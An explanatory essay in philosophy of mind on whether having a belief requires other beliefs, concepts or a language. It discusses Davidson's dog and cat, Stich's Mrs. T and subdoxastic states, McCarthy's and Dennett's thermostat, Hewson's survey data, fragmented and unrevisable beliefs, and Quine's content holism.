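# Does Holding a Belief Require Other Beliefs, Concepts and a Language?

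## What is a belief, and what could it mean to say that it needs other beliefs?

Philosophers use the word "belief" to mean the state of taking something to be true. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines it in much the same way, and its examples include the beliefs that God exists and that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. Most beliefs are more mundane than the belief that God exists. People believe that they have heads and that there is a mug on the desk, and they still believe these things while they are asleep or thinking about something else.

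Anyone who has one belief seems to have a great many, and a number of philosophers have argued that this is not a coincidence. W. V. Quine, Wilfrid Sellars, Donald Davidson, Stephen Stich and Robert Brandom held, for different reasons, that having a belief requires other beliefs, a stock of connected concepts, or a language in which people ask each other for reasons. Jerry Fodor, Ernest Lepore, Hans-Johann Glock and others have replied that a believer can do without some or all of these. The dispute bears on whether a dog, a baby, a computer program or a company can believe anything. "A belief needs other beliefs" can mean several things, and some of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

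### The terms

Suppose Nora believes that there is milk in the fridge. The content of her belief is what she believes about the world: that there is milk in the fridge. Her flatmate may only hope that there is, and a visitor may doubt it. Believing, hoping and doubting are three attitudes to the same content, and philosophers call such states propositional attitudes. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and its German translation express the same proposition.

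Concepts are the components of thoughts. The concept MILK (capitals mark concepts by convention) appears again when Nora thinks that milk is cheap, and FRIDGE when she thinks that the fridge is humming. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Fodor's main reason for believing in such components is that people can recombine them. Someone who can think that dogs are insipid and cats are resplendent can normally also think that dogs are resplendent and cats are insipid. We would expect this if thoughts have parts that the thinker can rearrange.

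A mind could conceivably work without reusable concepts. For example, an organism might have one internal state for detecting that it is raining and another for detecting that it is raining and windy, where the two states have no part in common. It would carry information about both situations, but it would have nothing like a concept of rain that it could reuse.

### Three accounts of belief, and a thermostat

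Most philosophers of mind broadly accept the representational account, on which Nora has something in her head that represents that there is milk in the fridge, and she can use it to reason and plan. Fodor thinks this is a sentence in an inner "language of thought". Fred Dretske starts with something simpler, an internal state whose function is to track a feature of the surroundings.

Dispositionalists hold that to believe there is milk in the fridge is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways. If Nora believes it, she will tend to walk past the shop without buying milk, say yes if her flatmate asks whether there is any, and show surprise if she finds none. On this view, what goes on inside her matters only because it produces these dispositions.

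Interpretationists, of whom Davidson and Daniel Dennett are the best known, focus on the same pattern of behaviour but define belief in terms of an interpreter. On their view, Nora believes that there is milk in the fridge if an interpreter looking at her behaviour as a whole would be correct to attribute that belief to her. The interpreter never attributes the belief alone, because it explains what she does only together with other beliefs and desires.

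Many philosophers also call themselves functionalists, meaning that they identify a belief by its typical causes and effects. Functionalism is compatible with treating a belief either as an inner sentence or as something an interpreter attributes.

The standard test case for all of these is a thermostat. John McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) describes one that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature and on when it is a degree below. McCarthy ascribed three beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. In his account, it has no beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or what it believes. He saw no need to say that it understands the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language,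 not the thermostat's.

McCarthy admitted that the example was partly a provocation and that nobody needs to mention beliefs to understand a thermostat. Still, taken at face value, it is a counterexample to nearly everything that Davidson or Brandom would say about belief. It is even more extreme than "three beliefs" suggests, because McCarthy matches each belief to a state of the device, and the thermostat can be in only one state, and so have exactly one belief, at a time. He also calls the three beliefs independent of one another, which is odd, since a room cannot be both too hot and too cold. We can see that those two beliefs conflict, but only the way the switch works prevents the thermostat from holding both at once.

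Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, proposed that a believer is any system about which we can make many reliable predictions by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. By this definition, a thermostat is a believer of the simplest kind, but a lectern isn't one. Saying that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there doesn't help us predict its behaviour, because we already knew it would stay put.

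A thermostat is a slightly better candidate for having beliefs, but Dennett heavily qualifies this concession because the device has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism, connected to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, we can say that it "believes" some A is too F or too G, where the letters could stand for almost anything.

Dennett then imagines improving the device. He gives it an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. He has it choose and buy its own fuel. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs unaltered, and it becomes more reasonable to say that its states are about heat and about this room. Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which the device starts to represent the world.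 If he is right, the added connections gradually make it more definite what the belief is about, and there is no point at which they turn a state into a belief.

Other accounts require more. Dispositionalists usually include assenting, being surprised and drawing conclusions among the dispositions involved in belief, and a thermostat does none of these. It would pass only if the test were whether it acts as though the room were too cold, which it does in one narrow way. Davidson's interpreter works with speech, so a thermostat offers nothing to interpret.

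Dretske considered a similar case in nature, marine bacteria containing tiny magnets that, in the northern hemisphere, steer them down towards sediment and away from water with too much oxygen. He counted this as representation but not as belief, because the bacteria lack an integrated set of such systems, acquired partly through learning. The thermostat doesn't learn either, so it doesn't count as having beliefs for the same reason. He thought that how much integration belief requires was largely a matter of terminology.

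We can infer little about how many other beliefs an account requires for a belief from whether it counts thermostats as having beliefs. Fodor's account rules thermostats out because they lack inner sentences, but nothing obvious prevents a creature that can have such sentences from having one without the others. Dennett is willing to credit a thermostat with beliefs, but on his view a state with hardly any connections has hardly any definite content.

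### Four claims that people run together

When philosophers say that beliefs need company, they may have any of these in mind:

1. *Belief holism*: one can have a belief only if one has many others. Stich's Mrs. T, who can still say that President McKinley was assassinated but no longer whether he is dead, is the best-known case in its favour.
2. *Content holism*: what a belief says depends on all, or very many, of the thinker's other beliefs. If Nora decides that oat drink is a kind of milk, then her belief about the fridge no longer says quite what it did. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web is the usual starting point.
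3. *Concepts come only in groups*: nobody could have the concept MILK and no other. They would also need DRINK, say, or ANIMAL.
4. *Belief requires a language, or the concept of belief*: a believer must be able to speak, or must be able to think of beliefs as beliefs, and so as things that can be false.

Content holism has two rivals. The milder one is molecularism, the thesis that a content depends on a limited set of other contents. Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, illustrates it with "chase", which a molecularist might define as "try to catch". Two people who both think of chasing as trying to catch can then mean the same thing by the word, however much they disagree about dogs, cars or the police. The more radical rival is atomism, the thesis that someone can have a content without having any particular other content.

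The four claims are logically separate, as an example from Dennett shows for the first two. The Greek philosopher Democritus had a systematic physics, which Dennett supposes for the sake of argument was entirely false. Democritus must also have had a vast number of everyday beliefs, such as beliefs about which house he lived in and what to look for in a good pair of sandals. Dennett argues that these would have stayed much the same if Democritus had forgotten his physics or changed his mind about it. So one can accept belief holism, holding that nobody believes anything about sandals without thousands of other everyday beliefs, and still reject full content holism by denying that a theory of atoms affects the content of a person's beliefs about sandals.

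The opposite combination is at least coherent. A belief's content might depend on whatever other beliefs the person has, even if the person could hold it without having any others. Similarly, the price of a house depends on the houses around it, but a house with none around it still has a price.

Having concepts is also distinct from having beliefs. A sceptic might have the usual stock of concepts and understand every question put to her, yet have made up her mind about only one. If such a person is possible, someone could have a single belief even if concepts come only in groups. Belief holists will deny that she is possible, but they need an argument for this beyond the claim that concepts come in groups. Conversely, the organism whose states have no parts in common might have many beliefs, if its states count as beliefs, but no concepts.

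Davidson discussed a dog barking at a tree that a squirrel has run up. He denied that the dog believes the squirrel is in the tree, partly because it lacks surrounding beliefs about trees, such as that they have roots and need water. Several critics, including Glock, answered that the dog has plenty of surrounding cognition, because it knows trees by their scent and by their use in marking territory. This answer disputes only the inference that a creature without language has no network of beliefs, not the claim that a belief requires one, so someone who finds it convincing can still be a holist about dogs' beliefs.

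### Having a belief, and our knowing that someone has it

Each of the four claims resembles a claim about evidence that is usually much easier to defend. Suppose Nora picks up an umbrella. Unless she also thinks that umbrellas keep water off and would rather stay dry, this is not a sign that she believes it will rain. Someone who enjoys getting wet may hold the same belief and leave the umbrella at home.

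Since Roderick Chisholm in the 1950s, philosophers have used this point effectively against attempts to define belief by outward behaviour alone. It also shows that an observer can't infer one of Nora's beliefs from her behaviour without assuming she has others. It doesn't settle whether Nora could *have* that one belief without the others.

Saying that we could never attribute a single belief on its own is different from saying that no one could have just one belief. How different depends on what sort of fact a belief is, and Dennett describes two pictures of it. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, a plain fact about a person's insides that observers can make educated guesses about. A doctor may need to know about a patient's fever, rash and travel history to identify the virus, but the patient could have the same virus without that travel history. On the second, having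 a belief is like having style or talent, and there is no hidden fact behind the pattern that observers respond to. If belief is like a virus, the claim about attribution only describes a limit on observers. If belief is more like style, the same claim comes close to settling that no one could have a single belief on its own.

Dennett himself wanted to keep part of both views. He held that anyone can choose whether to treat a system as a rational agent, but whether doing so would succeed is an objective matter. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would still miss something real if they failed to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares.

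In *The Science of Belief*, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022) take interpretationists to hold that attributing a belief to someone is enough for that person to have it. They object that a person who attributed beliefs to everyone else, but to whom nobody had ever attributed any, would have none. This objection counts against the view that somebody must actually do the interpreting, but Dennett and Davidson require only that the interpretation would work if someone tried it.

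McCarthy said openly that his reasons for ascribing beliefs to machines were "epistemological". We often can't observe a program's current state, a full simulation may be a billion times too slow, and it may be easier to find a fault by looking for a false belief. When the upstairs of his house grew too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. The cause was a stuck valve. Ascribing beliefs to the thermostats helped him work out what to check, and it would have been just as useful if thermostats had no beliefs.

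Whether anyone could tell that a creature has a particular belief or desire is a different question from whether the creature could have it, though the two are easily confused. Dennett asks how anyone could attribute a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy to a creature that could not say so. Probably nobody could, but that is a point about evidence. He then asks how a creature could come to have so specific a desire without language. That question needs its own argument, and Dennett offers part of one when he argues that people often have to say what they want in order to get it, and in saying it commit themselves to something more exact than they had in mind. Arguments about the dog and the squirrel need a similar extra step. English may have no words that capture exactly what the dog takes to be up the tree,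 but it doesn't follow that the dog takes nothing to be there.

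## Can someone have just one belief, and how well connected must a believer's beliefs be?

The philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story about a dog chasing the neighbour's cat to show that dogs think. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog misses the swerve and barks up at the oak, and anyone watching would say that it thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson retold the story in "Rational Animals" (1982) because he doubted that this remark was literally true. His reasons include the best-known argument that nobody can have just one belief.

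### The cat and the oak

Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree around. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree around? For a person, this kind of question has an answer. Nora might believe that the cat went up the oak but not that it went up the oldest tree around, because she has no idea how old the oak is. According to Notes from the Wired's *Rational Animals by Donald Davidson* (2025), a summary of the paper, Davidson thought the question makes no sense when we ask it about the dog.

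One could answer that the dog has a belief about the oak and leave open how the dog thinks of it. Davidson replied that the dog would still have to pick out the oak in some way. He thought it could hardly pick it out as a tree without some general beliefs about trees, such as that they can burn. The argument then runs as follows:

1. To believe that a cat went up an oak, one must think of something as a cat and of something else as an oak.
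2. Nobody can think of a thing as an oak without having many beliefs about oaks and about trees in general. The same goes for cats, and for places and going up.
3. Those further beliefs are beliefs too, so each of them has to meet the same condition.
4. So anyone who believes that a cat went up an oak has a great many other beliefs.

Step 3 need not lead to an infinite regress, because beliefs can support each other. Nora's belief that trees burn helps make her belief about the oak a belief about a tree, and her beliefs about particular oaks help make her belief that trees burn a belief about trees. The argument does have the odd consequence that nobody ever acquired a first belief and later a second. A child would have to acquire several beliefs more or less together, each becoming more definite as the others did.

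Davidson gave examples of the beliefs that someone must have about trees, but he held that there is no fixed list of them. Someone who wrongly thinks that oaks keep their leaves all winter is still thinking about oaks, and a child can think about trees without knowing that they need water. We can find an exception like this for nearly any belief about trees, so a critic might ask why someone couldn't think about trees without having any of these other beliefs.

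That doesn't follow, because a committee with a quorum of five can meet without any one of its members but still needs five people in the room. A quorum is a definite number, though, and Davidson gives none. If we removed Nora's beliefs about trees one at a time, he couldn't tell us which removal ended her belief about the oak. But some men are bald even though we can't say which lost hair made them bald, so the missing list doesn't make the argument invalid.

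The lack of a list of required beliefs is a bigger problem when Davidson has to answer critics such as Glock, who credit the dog with plenty of knowledge about trees. He needs to explain why knowing that trees burn counts towards thinking of something as a tree, while knowing that other dogs mark them does not. Without a list, or at least a rule for what belongs on it, he can only appeal to our sense that the dog doesn't know enough.

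Premise 2 has a further problem. According to the summary by Notes from the Wired, Davidson supports it by arguing that without a range of general beliefs, we would have no reason to identify the dog's belief as one about a tree. This is a point about our reasons for attributing the belief. An interpretationist can infer from it that the dog has no such belief. Someone who thinks that beliefs are sentences in the head can agree that we would have no reason to attribute the sentence to the dog, but hold that the dog may have it anyway.

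So a case would help Davidson if we knew that the person had the inner sentence but lacked the others that usually accompany it, and we still said that the person didn't believe it.

### Mrs. T

Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, described a very similar case. Mrs. T was a real person who worked for his family when he was a child. She had followed politics closely as a young woman, and the assassination of President McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her sixties she often told the story and explained how it had affected the politics of the day. In her seventies her memory began to fail, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. She first forgot recent things, such as where she had left her knitting. Later she couldn't say how the Senate differed from the House, what a president does, or who George Washington was.

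A few weeks before her death, Stich asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she said that he was assassinated. He asked whether McKinley was alive or dead, and she didn't remember. She couldn't say what an assassination is, whether an assassinated person dies, what dying is, or whether she had died. When he asked again what had happened to McKinley, she again said that he was assassinated.

Did she believe that McKinley was assassinated? Nearly everyone Stich asked said no, and thought it was obvious.

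Stich was attacking what he calls narrow causal accounts of belief. On these accounts, an inner state is the belief that all men are mortal because of the causal links it could have with other inner states, the senses and behaviour. Stich imagines that beliefs are sentences written on a tiny screen in the head. Both he and a man called Otto have "All men are mortal" on their screens. Stich also has "Socrates was a man", and he once concluded from the two sentences that Socrates was mortal. Otto has never drawn this conclusion because he has never heard of Socrates. But he would draw it if he learned about Socrates, so a causal theorist, who counts possible links as well as actual ones, will say that he and Stich have the same belief about men.

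Now suppose that Mrs. T's illness erased sentences from her screen one by one but left her reasoning intact. "McKinley was assassinated" is still there, and if someone restored the other sentences, it would combine with them just as it did in 1901. Its potential links are unchanged, so on a causal account it is still the same belief. But almost nobody agrees that she still has it, so Stich concluded that our ordinary notion of belief takes into account which other beliefs a person actually has, as well as how a state could interact with other beliefs.

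A causal theorist has a decent reply. Stich assumes that Mrs. T used to infer "dead" from "assassinated" through a separate stored sentence, which her illness erased. But her readiness to infer one directly from the other may have been among the causal links that made her state that particular belief. If so, the state has lost some of its causal potential, and the causal theorist can agree with everyone else that the belief is gone.

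This reply concedes that the belief required other beliefs, but not many. Mrs. T had also forgotten who Washington was and how long a president serves. If she had forgotten only those things, hardly anyone would deny that she knew what had happened to McKinley. Her case is so convincing because she no longer knew that assassinated people are dead. This fits molecularism better than it fits Davidson's view, because one particular belief seems to be necessary here.

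We could also say that Mrs. T had some other belief at the end, perhaps just that the sentence "McKinley was assassinated" is true. Stich notes that we sometimes attribute beliefs in words we don't understand ourselves, as when people report that Heidegger believed that nothing noths. When philosophers pressed Stich about the content of Mrs. T's belief, he answered that the question was senseless until someone defined "content". In his view, when we ordinarily talk about beliefs, we use sentences to describe people's states, and some states have no good description.

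### Paul, the child and the airship

Mrs. T had lost almost everything, so we can't tell from her case whether a believer needs many beliefs or only the relevant ones. Stich's next character, Paul, is more helpful here. He is an ordinary person living today who, by some freak, comes to have in his head a sentence from the physics of the distant future: "Hydrogen atoms are single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers." Our descendants have a whole theory in which this sentence plays a large part. Paul has only the sentence, though it sometimes leads him to say it aloud. Stich thinks we would hardly call it a belief, even though its potential links are the same as in the future scientists' heads.

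Paul has as many beliefs as anyone else, so he meets the bare requirement of belief holism. If his flower sentence isn't a belief, then having many other beliefs isn't enough to have a particular one, and at least some of the others have to bear on it.

Most people have something like Paul's sentence in their heads. Stich's eight-year-old son would say that E = mc², and so would most literate Americans over seven. Stich was strongly inclined to think that his son's belief was radically different from the one the boy would express with the same words if he kept up his interest in science for a decade or two. To hold that later belief, the boy needed many other beliefs to go with it.

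The last of these cases involves the future scientists again. Like us, they say that the Hindenburg, the German airship that burned in 1937, exploded because it was filled with hydrogen, but what they mean by this is bound up with negentropy flowers. Stich found that people who hadn't studied philosophy were inclined to answer "yes and no" when asked whether these scientists believe what we believe. A causal account gives one answer or the other, so he counted this wavering as evidence against it.

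These cases bear on different claims. With Mrs. T and Paul, the question is whether a person has a belief at all, while with the child and the airship we can grant that everyone believes something and ask whether they believe the same thing. Someone could easily say that the boy has a belief about E = mc², though a thin one.

Stich also reports a case in which large differences in connections seem to matter very little. Suppose someone tells both Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and a person who can see and hear that there is a cat in the next room. Most of us would say that they now believe the same thing, although only one of them could have formed that belief by seeing or hearing the cat. People become less sure if the story draws attention to Keller's blindness. Still, the case suggests that someone can lack entire ways of reaching a belief and still hold it, if they have enough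 other beliefs about cats and rooms.

### What people said when Hewson asked them

All of this relies on what people would ordinarily say, and Stich collected their answers informally. He warned that intuitions about belief shift with the wording of the question, and that a few intuitions that conflict with a theory are rarely enough to reject it unless someone has a better one.

In *Empirical Evidence Regarding the Folk Psychological Concept of Belief* (1994), Hewson put one of Stich's cases to 150 people, of whom 15 were psychology undergraduates and 135 had answered an international call by email. In the case, Tom, who lives today, has picked up a few facts about Dwight Eisenhower, whom he knows only as "Ike". Dick, who lives in Victorian England, has picked up exactly the same facts about Reginald Angell-James, an invented public figure who also went by "Ike". Each tells a friend that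 Ike was some kind of politician who played golf a lot. Stich had reported that most people say at first that Tom and Dick are expressing different beliefs, because they are talking about different men.

Hewson also wrote a version that stressed the similarities between the two Ikes, and two stories about identical twins. In one, Sara sees Jim walk past her window in a suit and takes him for his brother Sam. Elsewhere, Jane sees the real Sam walk past hers. Both women know Sam well, and both think "there goes Sam". In the other twin story, one of the women has never heard of Sam and has always called Jim "Sam". Each participant read one Ike story and one twin story and said whether the two people had the same belief or different ones. Hewson told half of them to think like a scientist predicting behaviour when answering.

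| Story | Plain question: same / different / unclear | Prediction question: same / different / unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Ike, Stich's wording | 40% / 37% / 23% | 39% / 26% / 35% |
| Ike, similarities stressed | 41% / 22% / 37% | 60% / 10% / 30% |
| Twins, both women know Sam | 69% / 14% / 17% | 67% / 11% / 22% |
| Twins, one woman calls Jim "Sam" | 44% / 40% / 16% | 34% / 32% / 34% |

Stich's prediction failed. No version produced a majority who said that the beliefs were different, and on his own wording people split almost evenly. Hewson went further and concluded that the data "strongly suggest" that people ordinarily favour a narrow account, on which only what is inside the believer counts.

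That is too strong, because only three of the eight results showed a clear preference for any answer, and each came from fewer than forty people. Two of the three came from the story in which both women know Sam. Hewson treats Sara's belief as being about Jim, since he is the man she sees. But Sara is surely thinking about Sam and is mistaken. If so, both women are thinking about the same man, and even someone who counts outside facts could call their beliefs the same. When the name "Sam" stood for different men, the answers were again split. The best evidence for Hewson is that 60 per cent said "same" about the two Ikes when the story stressed their similarities and the question was about prediction. Neither of those changes had a significant effect by itself.

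The Ike case is about whom a belief concerns, and Stich designed it so that Tom's surrounding beliefs match Dick's exactly, so it doesn't test his claim about Mrs. T. The comments people wrote when Hewson invited them to explain their answers are more relevant to her. Many of those who answered "different" didn't mention that there were two Ikes. They said that a Victorian and a modern man would have different ideas about golf. A substantial number said they couldn't tell whether the beliefs were the same without knowing more about what else Tom and Dick believed. Hewson gives no figures for these comments, but the people who made them seem to think that a belief depends on the believer's other beliefs. The comments are evidence that Stich was right about Mrs. T, though his failure with Ike should lower our confidence, since his report that nearly everybody agrees about her rests on the same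 kind of asking around.

### Information that never joins the network

Mrs. T's sentence was isolated because it had nothing left to combine with. A state could also be isolated because it had no way to combine with the many others available. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argued that we have many such states. He called them "subdoxastic", meaning below the level of belief. They carry information and help to produce beliefs, but we wouldn't call them beliefs.

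Grammar is the clearest example. English speakers can tell at once whether a new sentence is grammatical, but usually can't say how. Presumably something in them stores information about English grammar. Depth perception is another example. The vision scientist Béla Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of dots, one to each eye, with a patch of one copy shifted sideways. They saw the patch in front of the rest or behind it. Something in them must have measured the shift, but they could report only that some dots looked nearer. In experiments by E. H. Hess, men compared two nearly identical photographs of the same person, one retouched to enlarge the pupils. They found the retouched photograph more attractive and had no idea why.

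Stich thought two things separate beliefs from these states. We can normally become conscious of our beliefs and report them. Our beliefs are also what he called "inferentially promiscuous": almost any belief can lead to almost any other if we add suitable premises. Suppose a linguist believes that if English has a certain rule, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she comes to believe that English has the rule, she will conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But as a speaker of English, she may have had that rule stored in her head since childhood without it ever leading her to a conclusion about Chomsky.

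Gilbert Harman argued for ignoring the distinction. He held that we infer how far away something is from cues such as texture and overlap, and ultimately from the stimulation of the retina. He also held that only beliefs can take part in inference, so he was willing to call even retinal stimulations beliefs. Stich agreed that perception might involve something very like inference, but rejected the idea that only beliefs can take part in it. He added that even if we called all these states beliefs, psychologists would still need a word for the ones we can report and reason from freely, because those behave differently from the rest.

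I think this is right about grammar... 

and vision, but it sits awkwardly with Mrs. T. She could report her sentence about McKinley whenever anyone asked, and given suitable premises she could have drawn conclusions from it, so it has both of the marks that Stich gave in 1978. If she nevertheless lacked the belief, then a belief needs open routes to other beliefs and also some actual beliefs at the other end of them.

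### Beliefs in separate compartments

A believer's beliefs do not all have to be connected to one another. If they did, nobody would hold two contradictory beliefs for long, but people do.

Porot and Mandelbaum argue that we store beliefs in fragments, separate bodies of information that we retrieve in different situations. Part of their evidence is that if researchers ask someone several times what percentage of the world's roads are in India, the average of the guesses tends to be closer to the truth than any one of them, and it improves with a longer wait between guesses. Averaging helps only if the errors are at least partly independent. Porot and Mandelbaum think it is hard to see how the errors could be independent if all of a person's beliefs formed a single web, but that someone who consults different fragments on different days would be expected to make different mistakes.

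They also cite experiments on rats. A rat in a circular cage learns that a light means a shock is coming. In a rectangular cage, it sees the light without the shock until it stops reacting. Back in the circular cage, it sometimes reacts to the light again, though it has learned nothing new. The rat seems to keep both lessons, each tied to its own cage.

Neither finding is decisive. A person with a single store of vague information about India might also make different guesses on different days by drawing on it unevenly. And the rat may have learned an association between light and shock, which Porot and Mandelbaum themselves say cannot be true or false. But fragments would explain a lot of ordinary inconsistency. Porot and Mandelbaum also need fragments because they hold that people at first believe every proposition they come across and reject some afterwards. On this view, anyone who reads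 widely will pick up many contradictory beliefs and need some way of acting sensibly despite them.

Davidson thought that a believer must be largely rational, but he too divided the mind. As Marcia Cavell explains in her introduction to his *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he wanted to understand self-deception and weakness of will without describing people in contradictory terms. Suppose Nora has seen her flatmate's packed boxes and believes that he is moving out. Because she can't bear the thought, she also believes that he is staying. Davidson distinguished believing a contradiction from believing each half of one while keeping the halves apart, as Nora does. Her wish that he would stay causes her second belief but gives her no reason for it. To explain how this is possible, Davidson pictured the mind as containing several semi-independent structures, each made up of interlocking beliefs,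 desires, emotions and memories.

This is compatible with the network argument, which requires a belief to have many others around it but doesn't require them all to be in the same compartment. Both of Nora's beliefs about her flatmate draw on the same knowledge of boxes, rooms and rent. If they didn't, they wouldn't be about the same things, so they wouldn't contradict each other. Davidson's compartments therefore have to overlap a great deal, and a compartment with only one belief would be as much of a problem for him as a person with only one belief.

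### Beliefs that resist evidence

Someone can have many beliefs that bear on a particular belief and still not revise it to fit them. Porot and Mandelbaum report that people committed to a conspiracy theory about John F. Kennedy's death tend to become more confident of it after seeing mixed evidence. They think we update fairly well on matters we don't much care about, but protect the beliefs that make up our sense of who we are.

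Helton, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, thinks that a state is a belief only if the believer can rationally revise it in response to any sufficiently strong evidence against it that they are aware of. The revision has to come about in the right way. Suppose someone who believes that there are no extraterrestrials reads in a reliable newspaper that the government has captured one. He revises his belief rationally if he gives it up because of the report, but not if he falls off his chair in shock and the blow to his head wipes out the belief.

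Helton requires only a capacity to revise beliefs, and something may prevent a person from using it. A glass wrapped in thick padding is still fragile, although it won't break when someone hits it. Similarly, strong emotion or inattention may keep a person from revising a belief they could otherwise revise. Helton can therefore count the conspiracy theorist as a believer.

She argues that we are rationally required to revise our beliefs when we have strong enough evidence against them, and that nobody is required to do what they can't do, so we can revise our beliefs. The second premise is the doubtful one. We often call people irrational without first checking that they could do better, and it isn't obvious that we should take it back when we learn that they couldn't.

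Delusions make this question pressing. A man with the Capgras delusion is convinced that someone close to him, often his wife, has been replaced by a double. Stephens (2014), in *Framing the web*, argues that some such delusions can't be corrected, and that this is a by-product of how a healthy mind manages its beliefs. Almost anything we learn could bear on almost anything else we believe, and nobody has time to check. Stephens thinks that the mind therefore relies on rules of thumb and on specialised mechanisms that use only limited information. This makes it fast enough to be useful, but leaves some beliefs essentially unrevisable and some inconsistencies permanent.

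If Stephens is right about the mechanisms, Helton can't easily say that the man with Capgras has the capacity to revise his state but that something is blocking it. Her test is whether he could revise the state with his psychological mechanisms as they are, and on Stephens's account those mechanisms prevent it. She would have to say that he doesn't believe that his wife has been replaced, and is in some other state that resembles belief. The network argument doesn't support that conclusion. Unlike Mrs. T, he knows what a wife is and what a double is, and he can explain what follows if he is right, but none of this knowledge leads him to give up the idea.

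The reverse is true of Mrs. T. If someone she trusted had told her that McKinley was never assassinated, she might well have dropped the sentence. But if they had told her that he was alive, she would have seen no conflict with it. So being open to revision also depends on having other beliefs, because without them a person can't recognise anything as evidence against a belief.

### Half-believing

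So far we have asked whether the person in each case has the belief or not. Some philosophers think this is often a bad question, because the typical features of belief usually occur together but sometimes don't. Nora's belief about the milk, for example, normally comes with both the reactions that dispositionalists describe and a readiness to change her mind if someone shows her an empty shelf. When someone has only some of these features, we can say which ones she has, and there may be no further fact about whether she "really" has the belief.

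Partly believing something is different from being unsure of it. Someone who thinks rain is 60 per cent likely can hold that view as clearly and firmly as any other. If the man with Capgras is completely certain that his wife has been replaced, but never asks where she is or looks for her, he only partly believes it.

Dispositionalists can accept in-between cases most easily, since a person can have some of the relevant tendencies without the rest. Stich came close to the same idea about information in general. He held that a state represents that something is so if it resembles the corresponding belief in its causes, its effects or the conclusions it leads to. This resemblance comes in degrees, and how much we should require depends on what we are trying to explain. He still thought the distinction between beliefs and subdoxastic states was worth drawing, which is compatible with some states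 falling in between.

The obvious objection to calling a case "in between" is that it can become a way of avoiding hard questions. It would be lazy to use the label for a stored rule of grammar, which nobody can report and which plays no part in general reasoning, or for Nora's belief that there is milk in the fridge. The label is more useful for Mrs. T., who would tell a visitor that McKinley was assassinated but wouldn't be surprised to see him walk in. Once we know both of these things, we know how to treat what she says, and it isn't clear what we would learn by deciding whether she believed he was assassinated.

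If belief comes in degrees in this way, Davidson's conclusion needs restating. A state that occurred without any others would be at the bottom of the scale, and adding relevant beliefs would move it up. This would also explain why he couldn't say which other beliefs are required, or how many. Stich's son could grow up to be a physicist without there being a particular day when he began to believe that E = mc².

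## Does what a belief says depend on everything else the thinker believes?

When Stich asked people whether future scientists with a strange theory of hydrogen could share our belief about the Hindenburg, they wavered. A content holist would say no, because holists think the content of a belief depends on all the thinker's other beliefs. On this view, the scientists can't believe exactly what we believe about the airship, since they have different beliefs about hydrogen. By the same reasoning, no two people who differ about anything can share any belief.

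Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, shows how strong this doctrine is. Let Q(t) be the set of all Nora's thoughts at time t. On this doctrine, if T is one of her thoughts at t and T′ is one of her thoughts at a later time t′, then T and T′ are the same thought if and only if Q(t) = Q(t′). Suppose that between breakfast and lunch Nora learns that the post has come. The two sets now differ, so none of her breakfast thoughts has lasted until lunch. Ludwig doubts that anyone has ever seriously held this doctrine, but two well-known arguments, whose premises many philosophers accept, seem to lead to it.

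### Quine and the evidence for a single belief

Nora believes there is milk in the fridge, but she opens the door and sees none. She will probably give up the belief, but she could keep it if she decided that the milk was behind the juice, that she had opened the neighbour's fridge, or that she was hallucinating. What she saw counts against her belief only together with other things she believes.

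In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) claimed that all our statements about the world face experience "only as a corporate body". He pictured our beliefs as a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When an experience conflicts with the fabric, we have to change something, but we have many options. We could go on believing that there are brick houses on Elm Street, whatever we saw there, if we changed enough of our other beliefs. We could even give up a law of logic, as some people had proposed doing to simplify quantum mechanics. In practice we would revise the belief about Elm Street first, because we like to disturb as little as possible. Quine thought that calling a belief "close to experience" means little more than that we would be quick to revise it.

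This claim, known as confirmation holism, is about evidence. Quine (1969), in *Epistemology Naturalized*, added a premise that extends it to meaning:

1. What a sentence means depends purely on what would count as evidence for its truth. Quine credits this to the philosopher Charles Peirce.
2. Theoretical sentences have evidence only as parts of larger blocks of theory. He credits this to the physicist Pierre Duhem.
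3. So theoretical sentences have meaning only as parts of those blocks.

Even if both premises are true, they don't establish content holism. Quine made an exception for sentences that report observations. And although he said in 1951 that the unit was the whole of science, in 1969 he wrote of "blocks". The block that bears on Nora's milk includes beliefs about fridges, eyes and flatmates, but it is hard to see how it could include her opinion of Napoleon.

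Quine argued that two translations of a theory could differ greatly, sentence by sentence, and both be correct, as long as they agreed about what experience to expect from the theory as a whole. He concluded that we should give up the general idea of a proposition that a sentence expresses. His argument gives us reason to doubt that Nora's belief has a content of its own at all, whereas a content holist thinks it has one that depends on everything else she believes.

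Fodor denies that meaning depends on evidence. He can agree with Duhem that geologists need a great deal of physics to find out how old a rock is, and still hold that "this rock is four billion years old" is simply about the rock and its age. Michael Dummett, an Oxford philosopher, did connect meaning with verification, but he thought that understanding a sentence requires only a limited part of the language. Ludwig answers a related argument, that the content of each belief depends on the speaker's other beliefs because we have to judge an interpretation of a speaker as a whole. He replies that we also have to judge theories of comets as wholes, and we don't conclude that each comet's identity depends on all the others.

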